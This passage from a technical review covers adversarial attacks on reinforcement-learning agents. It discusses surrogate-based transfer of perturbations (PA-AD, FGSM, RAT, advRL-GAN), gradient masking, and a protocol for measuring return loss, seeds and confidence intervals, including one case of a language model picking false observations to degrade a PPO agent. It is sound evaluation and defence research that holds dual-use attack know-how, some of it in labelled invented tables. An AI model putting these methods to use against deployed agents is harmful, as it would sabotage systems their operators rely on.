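Sun and colleagues' optimality proof for PA-AD does not apply when the attacker uses a surrogate. A director trained against a surrogate learns the best attack on the surrogate's policy, and an actor that uses the surrogate's gradients may not move the target in the direction the director chose. Sun and colleagues mention that an attacker could transfer PA-AD's perturbations but consider this outside their paper's scope.

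The director probably transfers better than the actor. Which actions are ruinous in which states depends largely on the environment, so a director could remain useful against a target that plays in a similar way. Behzadan and Hsu's imitations identified ruinous moments well even when their perturbations hardly ever changed the target's action. The actor has the harder task of making the target take a particular action. In the CyberStrike experiments, transferred attacks never made a DQN agent take the attacker's chosen action. Attacks aimed at reward may therefore need a better surrogate than attacks that merely disturb the agent.

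One recent experiment is more encouraging for the attacker. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer to produce each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and earlier perturbations. From recorded attacks, they estimate the advantage $A$ of each perturbation, meaning how much better it serves the attacker than what is typical in that situation. They compress it to

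$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|},$$

which always lies between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, so that a few wild overestimates can't dominate the training. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage attainable in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it.

For the black-box tests, every attack used a substitute policy that the attacker had trained in the same game. He and colleagues attacked DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in Breakout, with ten runs for each. Averaged over the four agents, the scores were:

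| Attack | With the target's network | With a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | 395 |
| FGSM | 36 | 124 |
| Lin and colleagues' timed attack | 54 | 69 |
| PA-AD | 53 | 109 |
| advRL-GAN | 28 | 45 |
| Advantage-based transformer | 7 | 23 |

The transformer kept about 96% of its white-box effect, PA-AD about 84% and FGSM about 75%. Planning for reward therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer. PA-AD also did less damage than FGSM even with full access to the target, whereas Sun and colleagues found the reverse for an A2C agent in Breakout. This difference is probably due more to how well the director was trained than to the method itself.

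The timed attack kept about 95% of its effect, but this may be due to the Carlini-Wagner method, which Lin and colleagues use to compute their perturbations, rather than to good timing. EDGE, another attack in the comparison that uses this method, kept almost as much of its effect, with scores of 46 and 59. An experiment that changed only the timing, or only the method, would show which is responsible.

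He and colleagues attribute FGSM's weak transfer partly to overfitting to the substitute. This is hard to reconcile with Inkawhich and colleagues' argument that single-step attacks overfit less. He and colleagues also suggest that the substitute's gradients don't match the target's, and that mismatch is enough to explain the weak transfer on its own.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues also transferred perturbations between Dreamer agents, on a task where a simulated arm has to reach a target. The value suppression and policy entropy attacks transferred best on average. Perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE left the other agents with an average score of about 0.23 to 0.24, compared with about 0.45 for those from the original Dreamer. For either source, the average hardly varied between attacked agents. This could be because the perturbations damaged something that all the agents need, such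 as the visible position of the arm or the target, but the result comes from only one task.

Timing rules can transfer too, at least in principle. Li and colleagues moved their learned rules between five Atari games but computed each perturbation on the target's own network, so their experiment tests only the timing. Each rule scored between 0.75 and 0.98 on their combined measure in the game it was trained on, and between 0.04 and 0.64 in other games.

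The lowest scores seem to come from attackers that never strike. Such an attacker would score $\frac{1}{2} \times (21 - 17.91)/42 \approx 0.04$ in Pong, which matches the scores of the rules from Seaquest and Fishing Derby there. Both rules also scored 0.48 in Ms. Pac-Man, which may likewise be an idle attacker's score in that game.

A transferred score near 0.5 could come from a useful rule, from constant attack or, in some games, from doing nothing. An attacker that perturbs every frame, changes every action and wipes out the return earns 0.5, because its attack rate cancels its success rate. Li and colleagues nevertheless regard scores of around 0.5 as a sign that some ability carries over. The rules transferred much better to other perturbation methods. In Seaquest, a rule trained with PGD scored 0.81 with either PGD or FGSM and 0.72 with the Carlini-Wagner method.

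None of the studies described here reports both an action-change rate and return loss for the same reward-directed attack under transfer. Li and colleagues report both, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues report return with a related measure, but both groups compute perturbations on the target's own network. Zhang, Tan and colleagues test transferred attacks, as do He and colleagues, but both groups measure them by return alone. It is therefore unknown whether the transformer beats FGSM on a substitute because it changes more of the target's actions or because the changes it causes reduce return more.

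### Learning from the target's responses

An attacker who can try perturbations on the target itself doesn't need them to transfer. SA-RL, for example, needs only the target's rewards under attack. But the attacker has to practice against the target for a long time, which a real system's owner might notice. This approach also becomes harder as observations get larger. SA-RL came close to PA-AD or beat it on robots with 17 numbers in each observation, but fell well behind on Ant, which has 111 numbers in each.

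The advRL-GAN attack is designed to avoid both surrogates and large search spaces. It uses reinforcement learning to guide an image generator, so the attacker chooses a point in the generator's smaller internal space instead of setting every pixel. Its score of 45 in the Breakout table doesn't show how well it works with feedback from the target, because He and colleagues gave it a substitute policy, as they did for every other attack.

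If the target reveals its action probabilities, an attacker can also estimate gradients by changing one input value at a time and observing how the probabilities change. With two queries per value, this takes 34 queries per step for HalfCheetah and 56,448 for a stack of Atari frames. The estimate replaces the surrogate's gradients, but by itself it only helps the attacker change the next action.

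Pattanaik and colleagues' random search suggests a way to combine the two kinds of information. The attacker could try several perturbations on the target, observe which action each one produces, and use a surrogate's Q-values only to pick the worst of those actions for the target. The surrogate would need to predict which actions reduce the target's reward, but not how the target's network responds to small changes in its input. None of these studies tests that combination.

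## How to evaluate attacks on agents

An evaluation has to start from what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the agent to do its job badly, the right measure is return loss. If the attacker wants one specific behaviour, such as a warehouse robot putting a parcel on a particular shelf, the right measure is how often the robot does it. If the concern is safety, the measure is how often the agent breaks safety rules, or the resulting safety cost. Fan and colleagues' driving attack raised this cost steeply while barely changing the return.

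Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RAT*, give the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker who minimises the robot's return will lead it away from the coins, but has no reason to lead it into the bomb unless the reward function penalises that. Their own attack uses preferences between pairs of short recordings to train a policy that behaves as the attacker wants. They then train an adversary whose perturbations make the target agent act like that policy. One set of tests used simulated robot arms that had each learned a task, and the attacker's goal was to make the arm do the opposite, such as closing a window instead of opening it. These are the success rates, in per cent:

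| Behaviour the attacker wants | Random noise | PA-AD | SA-RL | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 1.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| Close the window | 5.5 | 38.5 | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| Close the drawer | 0.0 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 92.0 |
| Close the faucet | 0.5 | 19.0 | 7.0 | 96.0 |

The versions of PA-AD and SA-RL in the table were rewarded for producing the attacker's chosen behaviour, so all three attacks had the same goal. The results therefore show that RAT is better at producing that behaviour, but not how often an attack designed only to lower the agent's return would produce it by accident.

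RAT does not stand out when attacks are compared by return. Bai and colleagues also attacked hardened agents on four tasks, and RAT produced the lowest return in only 5 of 16 combinations of agent and task. If the three attacks were equally harmful, each would produce the lowest return about that often.

### What to measure

A study of transferred attacks on return needs at least these measurements:

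| Measurement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Return without an attack | Mistaking a poor agent for a robust one |
| Return under matched noise | Crediting the surrogate with harm that any disturbance would do |
| Return under a white-box attack | Mistaking a bad surrogate for a robust target |
| Return under a transferred attack | Assuming that an outsider can do as much harm as an insider |
| Action-change rates on surrogate and target | Misjudging why an attack failed |
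| The states behind each rate | Comparing rates from different situations |
| Results at several budgets | Drawing conclusions from a budget at which every attack works, or none does |
| Several independently trained surrogates and targets | Generalising from one unusual pair |

In the first four rows, the rate of the chosen behaviour replaces return for a targeted attack, and the safety cost replaces it for a safety test.

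The return without an attack matters even when evaluating robustness. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the four-legged Ant robot to do as well as possible under the strongest attacks. The worst attack they tried reduced its return only from 1,709 to 1,648. An ordinary controller's return fell from 5,381 to −3,107 under its worst attack, but was still 5,329 under random noise. The robust controller is the better choice only if a capable attacker is a real possibility.

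The action-change rates of the surrogate and the target help explain why an attack failed. If the surrogate's actions rarely change, the attack failed on the surrogate itself, so transfer wasn't tested. If the surrogate's actions change and the target's don't, the perturbation didn't transfer. If both change but the target's return doesn't fall, the new actions were about as good as the old ones.

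Experimenters should measure these rates on a fixed set of clean observations, so that every attack is tested on the same inputs, and also during attacked episodes, where the rates relate directly to return.

It also helps to separate important states from unimportant ones. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, weight each state by

$$w(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

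An attack that changes 30% of actions overall could change 33% in the nine-tenths of states with the lowest weights and 3% in the rest, which would explain a small return loss. Like Lin and colleagues' timing rule, this weight compares only the best and worst actions, so where the Q-values are reliable, it is better to report how much the attack's changes to actions lowered the Q-value on average.

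An evaluation should include at least one perturbation budget at which random noise does little harm and the white-box attack does not reduce the agent's return to its minimum. At other budgets, the effect of a transferred attack can differ little from the effects of the other two.

### Normalising return loss

A loss of 30 points is enormous in Pong and trivial in RoadRunner. To compare tasks, one can divide the loss by the amount the agent could lose:

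$$L = \frac{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{attacked}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{floor}}},$$

where each $G$ is an average undiscounted return. A score of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that the agent has fallen to the floor. Korkmaz's impact score has this form, with an agent that always takes its worst action as the floor. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual convention for comparing Atari agents, which gives a random agent 0 and an average human 1.

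The choice of floor can reverse a comparison, as these invented results show:

| | Robot task | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Return without an attack | 1,000 | 21 |
| Return under attack | 300 | −8 |
| Return of a random policy | 200 | −20 |
| Lowest possible return | −600 | −21 |
| Normalised loss, random policy as floor | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Normalised loss, lowest return as floor | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The attack looks more harmful on the robot task than in Pong if the floor is a random policy's return, but less harmful if the floor is the lowest possible return. The choice of floor barely changes the result in Pong because a random player loses almost every point.

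A random policy is usually the more useful floor because anyone can measure its return, and an agent whose return falls that low no longer benefits from its training. The lowest possible return is often unknown, and attacks within the budget may be unable to reach it. With a random floor, a score above 1 means that the attacker has made the agent do worse than chance. Researchers shouldn't round such scores down to 1. They also shouldn't round negative scores up to 0, because an attack can raise an agent's return. One attack that Li, Lv and colleagues tried on a robust Hopper controller raised its return from 2,101 to 3,156.

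Their own measure is the relative change in return, which in effect uses zero as the floor. The ordinary Ant controller's loss is 1.58, which is above 1 because its return became negative. But zero has no special meaning on this task. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the designers added one point to the reward for each step, all returns would rise by 1,000 and the best behaviour would stay the same, but the loss would fall to 1.33. A score that used a random policy's return as the floor would not change, because that return would also rise by 1,000.

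Normalising against any floor helps little when the agent barely outperforms it. If the agent earns 210 and a random policy earns 200, a loss of only 5 points gives a normalised score of 0.5. Evaluations should therefore always report the raw returns alongside the normalised score.

### Seeds and episodes

Two agents trained in the same way from different random seeds can end up with different weaknesses. One agent can also score differently from one episode to the next. More episodes reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. If an experimenter attacks $n$ independently trained agents for $m$ episodes each, the standard error of the average return is

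$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{agent}}$ is the spread of the agents' true averages and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ the spread of one agent's episodes.

If the standard deviation is 15 points between agents ($\sigma_{\text{agent}}$) and 30 points between episodes of the same agent, running 20 episodes on each of five agents gives a standard error of 7.3. Treating the 100 episodes as independent would give 3.4, less than half the correct value. Running ten times as many episodes per agent would reduce the error only to 6.8, while spreading the original 100 episodes over 20 agents would reduce it to 4.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote", and such a result provides no estimate of $\sigma_{\text{agent}}$.

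Trained attackers vary in the same way. On another window task, RAT succeeded 72.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 45, so the attack must have succeeded almost every time in some of the averaged batches and almost never in others. If each batch had its own trained attacker, few of those attackers would have had a success rate near 72.5%.

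Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals in place of bare averages and significance tests. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes. They could then check how well intervals computed from a few runs captured the true value. Their preferred method is the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as the experiment has, with replacement.
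2. Compute the overall score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The method works with only ten runs partly because it pools all the games. For a single game, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, with Student's t interval as an alternative when the data meet its assumptions. The t interval is wider for small samples, extending 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average with five agents, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

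Transfer experiments are harder to analyze because each result depends on both a surrogate and a target. Five surrogates and five targets make 25 pairs, but one weak target affects five of them. The bootstrap should therefore resample surrogates and targets separately and use the pairs they form. If the question is about one deployed agent, the target should stay fixed, and only the surrogates and episodes should vary.

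To compare an attack with noise, the experimenter should run both on the same targets and compute an interval for the difference, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Making many comparisons also produces some false positives. If six attacks, each tested at four budgets in five games, were no better than noise, about six of the 120 comparisons would still pass a 5% test by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests correcting the intervals for the number of comparisons.

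Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising results across many games with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs. This prevents one extraordinary game from dominating a ranking of algorithms, but it is less suited to evaluating attacks, because the worst quarter may matter most in a safety test. Their performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score, still show those runs.

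### Likely harm and possible harm

Transfer tests show what a realistic outsider could do only if the simulated attacker has no more information than a real one would. Experimenters can easily break this rule by accident, for instance by trying ten surrogates on the target and reporting the best, or by adjusting the step size until the target's return falls. An outsider who can't observe the results can't choose a surrogate or step size this way. Experimenters can instead make these choices beforehand by testing attacks on one surrogate set aside as a stand-in for the target. The average result over surrogates then estimates what one attacker should expect, and the result from the best surrogate indicates what might happen if many attackers tried.

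How badly the agent can fail is a separate question, and it calls for the strongest attack available, with full access to the agent and knowledge of its defences. The lowest return over all permitted attackers is at most the lowest return that any tested attack produced:

$$\min_{\nu} G_\nu \le \min_{k} G_{\nu_k} .$$

More attacks can only bring the right-hand side down towards the true minimum. For this reason, Liang and colleagues test each agent with several attacks and compare its return without an attack to its worst return under any of them. Their results for BankHeist, with an L-infinity budget of 3/255, show why one attack is not enough:

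| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 | 754 |

SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' robust agent, RADIAL-DQN comes from another defence, and WocaR-DQN is Liang and colleagues' own. PGD did the most damage to the ordinary agent and almost none to the other three. A test with PGD alone would have put SA-DQN's loss at 6%, although PA-AD could cause a loss of 61%. PA-AD is not always the strongest attack either. In tests by Li, Lv and colleagues, it reduced the ordinary Hopper controller's return to 823, while SA-RL reduced it to 79. On Walker2d, PA-AD was stronger, reducing the return to 336, compared with 719 under SA-RL.

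When several attacks are tested, the agent's lowest average return tends to be too low, partly because of chance variation between episodes. If six attacks are equally harmful and each average has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest will be about 6 points below the true value on average. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attack on one set of episodes and reporting the agent's return under that attack on a new set.

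An agent may also learn to resist only the attacker it trained against. Liang and colleagues describe a Walker agent that trained against PA-AD and learned to hop on one leg, which they think may be a sign of such narrow resistance. The final test should therefore include new attackers trained against the finished agent.

Attacks give an upper limit on the worst-case return. Liang and colleagues also estimate a lower limit without running an attacker at all. Write $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ for the set of actions that some permitted perturbation can make the agent take in state $s$. The worst-attack value then satisfies

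$$\underline{Q}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

The value of an action under attack follows the ordinary action-value equation, except that the attacker chooses every later action from those it can make the agent take. The exact set of these actions is hard to compute for a neural network, so the calculation uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. This overstates the attacker's strength, so the result is a lower bound on the action's value under the worst attack.

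In practice a second network learns these values, and because it makes errors, the bound is no longer guaranteed. During training on Walker2d and Ant, the estimates followed the same trend as the return under PA-AD, but on a different scale because the training procedure rescales rewards. The estimate can therefore help to compare agents or track progress, but it does not prove that an agent's return will stay above a particular value.

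### When a gradient attack fails

If a PGD attack does not reduce an agent's return, the agent may be robust, or PGD may have missed a perturbation that would reduce it. PGD follows the gradient, and in some networks the gradient does not point toward harmful perturbations.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, found a clear case in image classification. They trained two small convolutional networks, with four and six layers, and a ResNet-18 on three sets of labelled photographs. One version of each network learned by ordinary supervised training. Another learned by reinforcement: it chose a label, received a reward of 1 if the label was correct, and went on to the next image. Here are the accuracies, in per cent, of the six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes:

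| Training | No attack | PGD, own gradients | PGD, transferred from supervised network | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.7 | 5.0 | – | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| Reinforcement | 88.5 | 55.8 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement with adversarial examples | 87.6 | 48.6 | 30.9 | 36.3 | 32.4 |

PGD alone overstated the reinforcement-trained network's robustness. Under PGD, it was about eleven times as accurate as the supervised network. But perturbations from the supervised network reduced its accuracy to 8.3%, so harmful perturbations existed within the budget and PGD had failed to find them. The two networks were almost equally accurate under APGD, a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack, and Square, a random search that needs no gradients.

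The APGD and Square columns probably use a different budget or norm from the PGD columns, since the supervised network did better under APGD than under PGD, supposedly the weaker attack. It is safer to compare networks within the APGD and Square columns than to compare those columns with the PGD columns.

Zou and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients. During a PGD attack on the supervised network, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the attack kept moving in roughly the same direction. For the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to partly undo the previous one. Its gradients were also much smaller.

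Adversarial training made the network more robust to every attack except PGD with its own gradients. But this network was also less accurate under transferred perturbations than under perturbations computed from its own gradients. Perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained supervised network reduced its accuracy further, to 22.6%, so its 48.6% accuracy under PGD also greatly overstated its robustness.

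None of these networks controls anything over time, so the experiment is not evidence that Atari or robot agents have misleading gradients. It is also unclear whether reinforcement caused the effect. Only a correct guess earns a reward, so under Zou and colleagues' formula, the average update for an image has the same direction as the supervised update and differs only in size. The reinforcement-trained networks also trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the supervised networks, and the longer training may have changed the gradients.

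Rounding can make an agent's gradients useless to an attacker. Suppose a DQN rates one action 200 points above the rest, and the attacker converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. The other actions get a probability of about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM adds no perturbation and the agent appears perfectly robust. The attacker can avoid this problem by using the gradient of the difference between two Q-values instead.

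The search for a strong attack has probably failed if the agent's return rises with the attack budget, or if a gradient attack does worse than random search. Return shouldn't rise with the budget because the strongest attack within a large budget does at least as much harm as the strongest within a small one. Comparisons with a transferred attack need more care for agents than for classifiers, because a transferred attack can reduce return further just by causing more harmful mistakes. The action-change rate is a clearer signal. If the same method at the same budget changes more of the target's actions when it uses a surrogate's gradients than when it uses the target's own, the target's gradients are probably misleading.

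### Available tools

Existing software covers parts of this protocol. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that wraps the two functions most simulators share, one to start an episode and one to advance it by a step. Users can insert code before or after each call, for instance to perturb the observation, and give an attack access to the agent's network. The tool can log every state, action and reward. It can't yet run tests in parallel, so a design with many surrogates, targets and budgets could take a long time to run.

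In one demonstration, Gross and colleagues attack an agent with FGSM in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley within 200 steps. They map the positions and speeds at which the attack changes the agent's action. Most are near the start or on the left, where the car builds up momentum. They don't report whether the car still got out, so the demonstration measures action changes, not return loss. They also class random noise as a special kind of adversarial attack, which is reasonable for finding faults, but a transfer study has to keep noise separate as a control.

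*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025) provides more than sixty tasks, some with safety constraints, and can disturb an agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. The user sets the type and frequency of the disturbance and can connect any attack algorithm. The paper's experiments mostly use random noise or changes to the environment, such as different gravity or wind, but in one, a large language model receives the task, state and reward, then chooses false observations for a PPO agent controlling Ant. This attack reduced the agent's return more than uniform noise limited to the same range, 0.2 to 0.8.

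The noise in that range averages 0.5, and the language model could choose 0.8 every time, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model's choice of perturbation from the effect of the perturbation's size. A comparison with noise of matched size would separate them, and the user could add that noise through the same interface. Agarwal and colleagues' free library, *rliable*, computes their intervals and performance profiles. Experimenters still have to write their own code for surrogates, matched noise and paired action-change rates.

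### A worked example

The results below are invented. They describe a game with episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, in which a random policy's score of 100 points is the floor. They cover ten ordinary agents, ten hardened agents and ten surrogates. All agents are deterministic, the L-infinity budget is 0.01 unless the table gives another, and the rates come from attacked episodes.

| Condition | Surrogate's actions changed | Target's actions changed | Return | Normalised loss (95% interval) | Points lost per change |
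|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agents** | | | | | |
| No attack | – | – | 500 | 0 | – |
| Matched noise | – | 10% | 480 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 0.20 |
| Transferred FGSM | 80% | 30% | 440 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) | 0.20 |
| Noise, budget 0.04 | – | 30% | 440 | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) | 0.20 |
| Transferred reward-directed attack | 45% | 15% | 300 | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75) | 1.33 |
| White-box FGSM | – | 80% | 260 | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68) | 0.30 |
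| White-box reward-directed attack | – | 50% | 80 | 1.05 (1.00 to 1.10) | 0.84 |
| **Hardened agents** | | | | | |
| No attack | – | – | 400 | 0 | – |
| Matched noise | – | 2% | 397 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.15 |
| White-box FGSM | – | 4% | 391 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.23 |
| Transferred FGSM | 80% | 25% | 340 | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.24 |

Without an attack, the ordinary agents earn 400 points more than a random policy. Noise of the same size as the attack lowers their score by 20 points and changes a tenth of their actions, so an attack built on any surrogate has to have a larger effect than that.

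Transferred FGSM changes the surrogate's action on 80% of steps but the target's on only 30%. It still reduces the target's return three times as much as random noise with the same budget. Noise with four times the budget changes as many actions and reduces return as much. Using the surrogate therefore lets the attacker change more actions within a small budget, but those changes are no more harmful than the ones caused by noise.

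The transferred reward-directed attack changes half as many actions as transferred FGSM but reduces return by more than three times as much. Ranking the two by action transfer rate would therefore put the less damaging attack first. The wide interval, from 0.25 to 0.75, suggests that the result depends heavily on the surrogate or the target. Separate averages for each surrogate and each target would show which.

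White-box FGSM lowers the agents' return by 240 points, so its transferred version keeps a quarter of the effect. Under the white-box reward-directed attack, the agents do worse than a random policy, with a normalised loss above 1. Each change reduces return by less than under the transferred version, perhaps because the agents soon have little left to lose. Their worst-case return is at most 80 points, and a better attack could lower it further.

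When nobody attacks them, the hardened agents earn 100 points less than unhardened ones. Transferred FGSM changes 25% of their actions, about six times as many as white-box FGSM, which uses their own gradients. Those gradients are probably misleading. Noise also hardly affects the agents, so testing only with noise and white-box FGSM would make them look robust.

Transferred FGSM lowers both groups' scores by 60 points, so the hardening gave no protection against this attack. The normalised loss is higher for the hardened agents only because they started with lower scores. The obvious next test is a version of the reward-directed attack that doesn't rely on the hardened agents' gradients.
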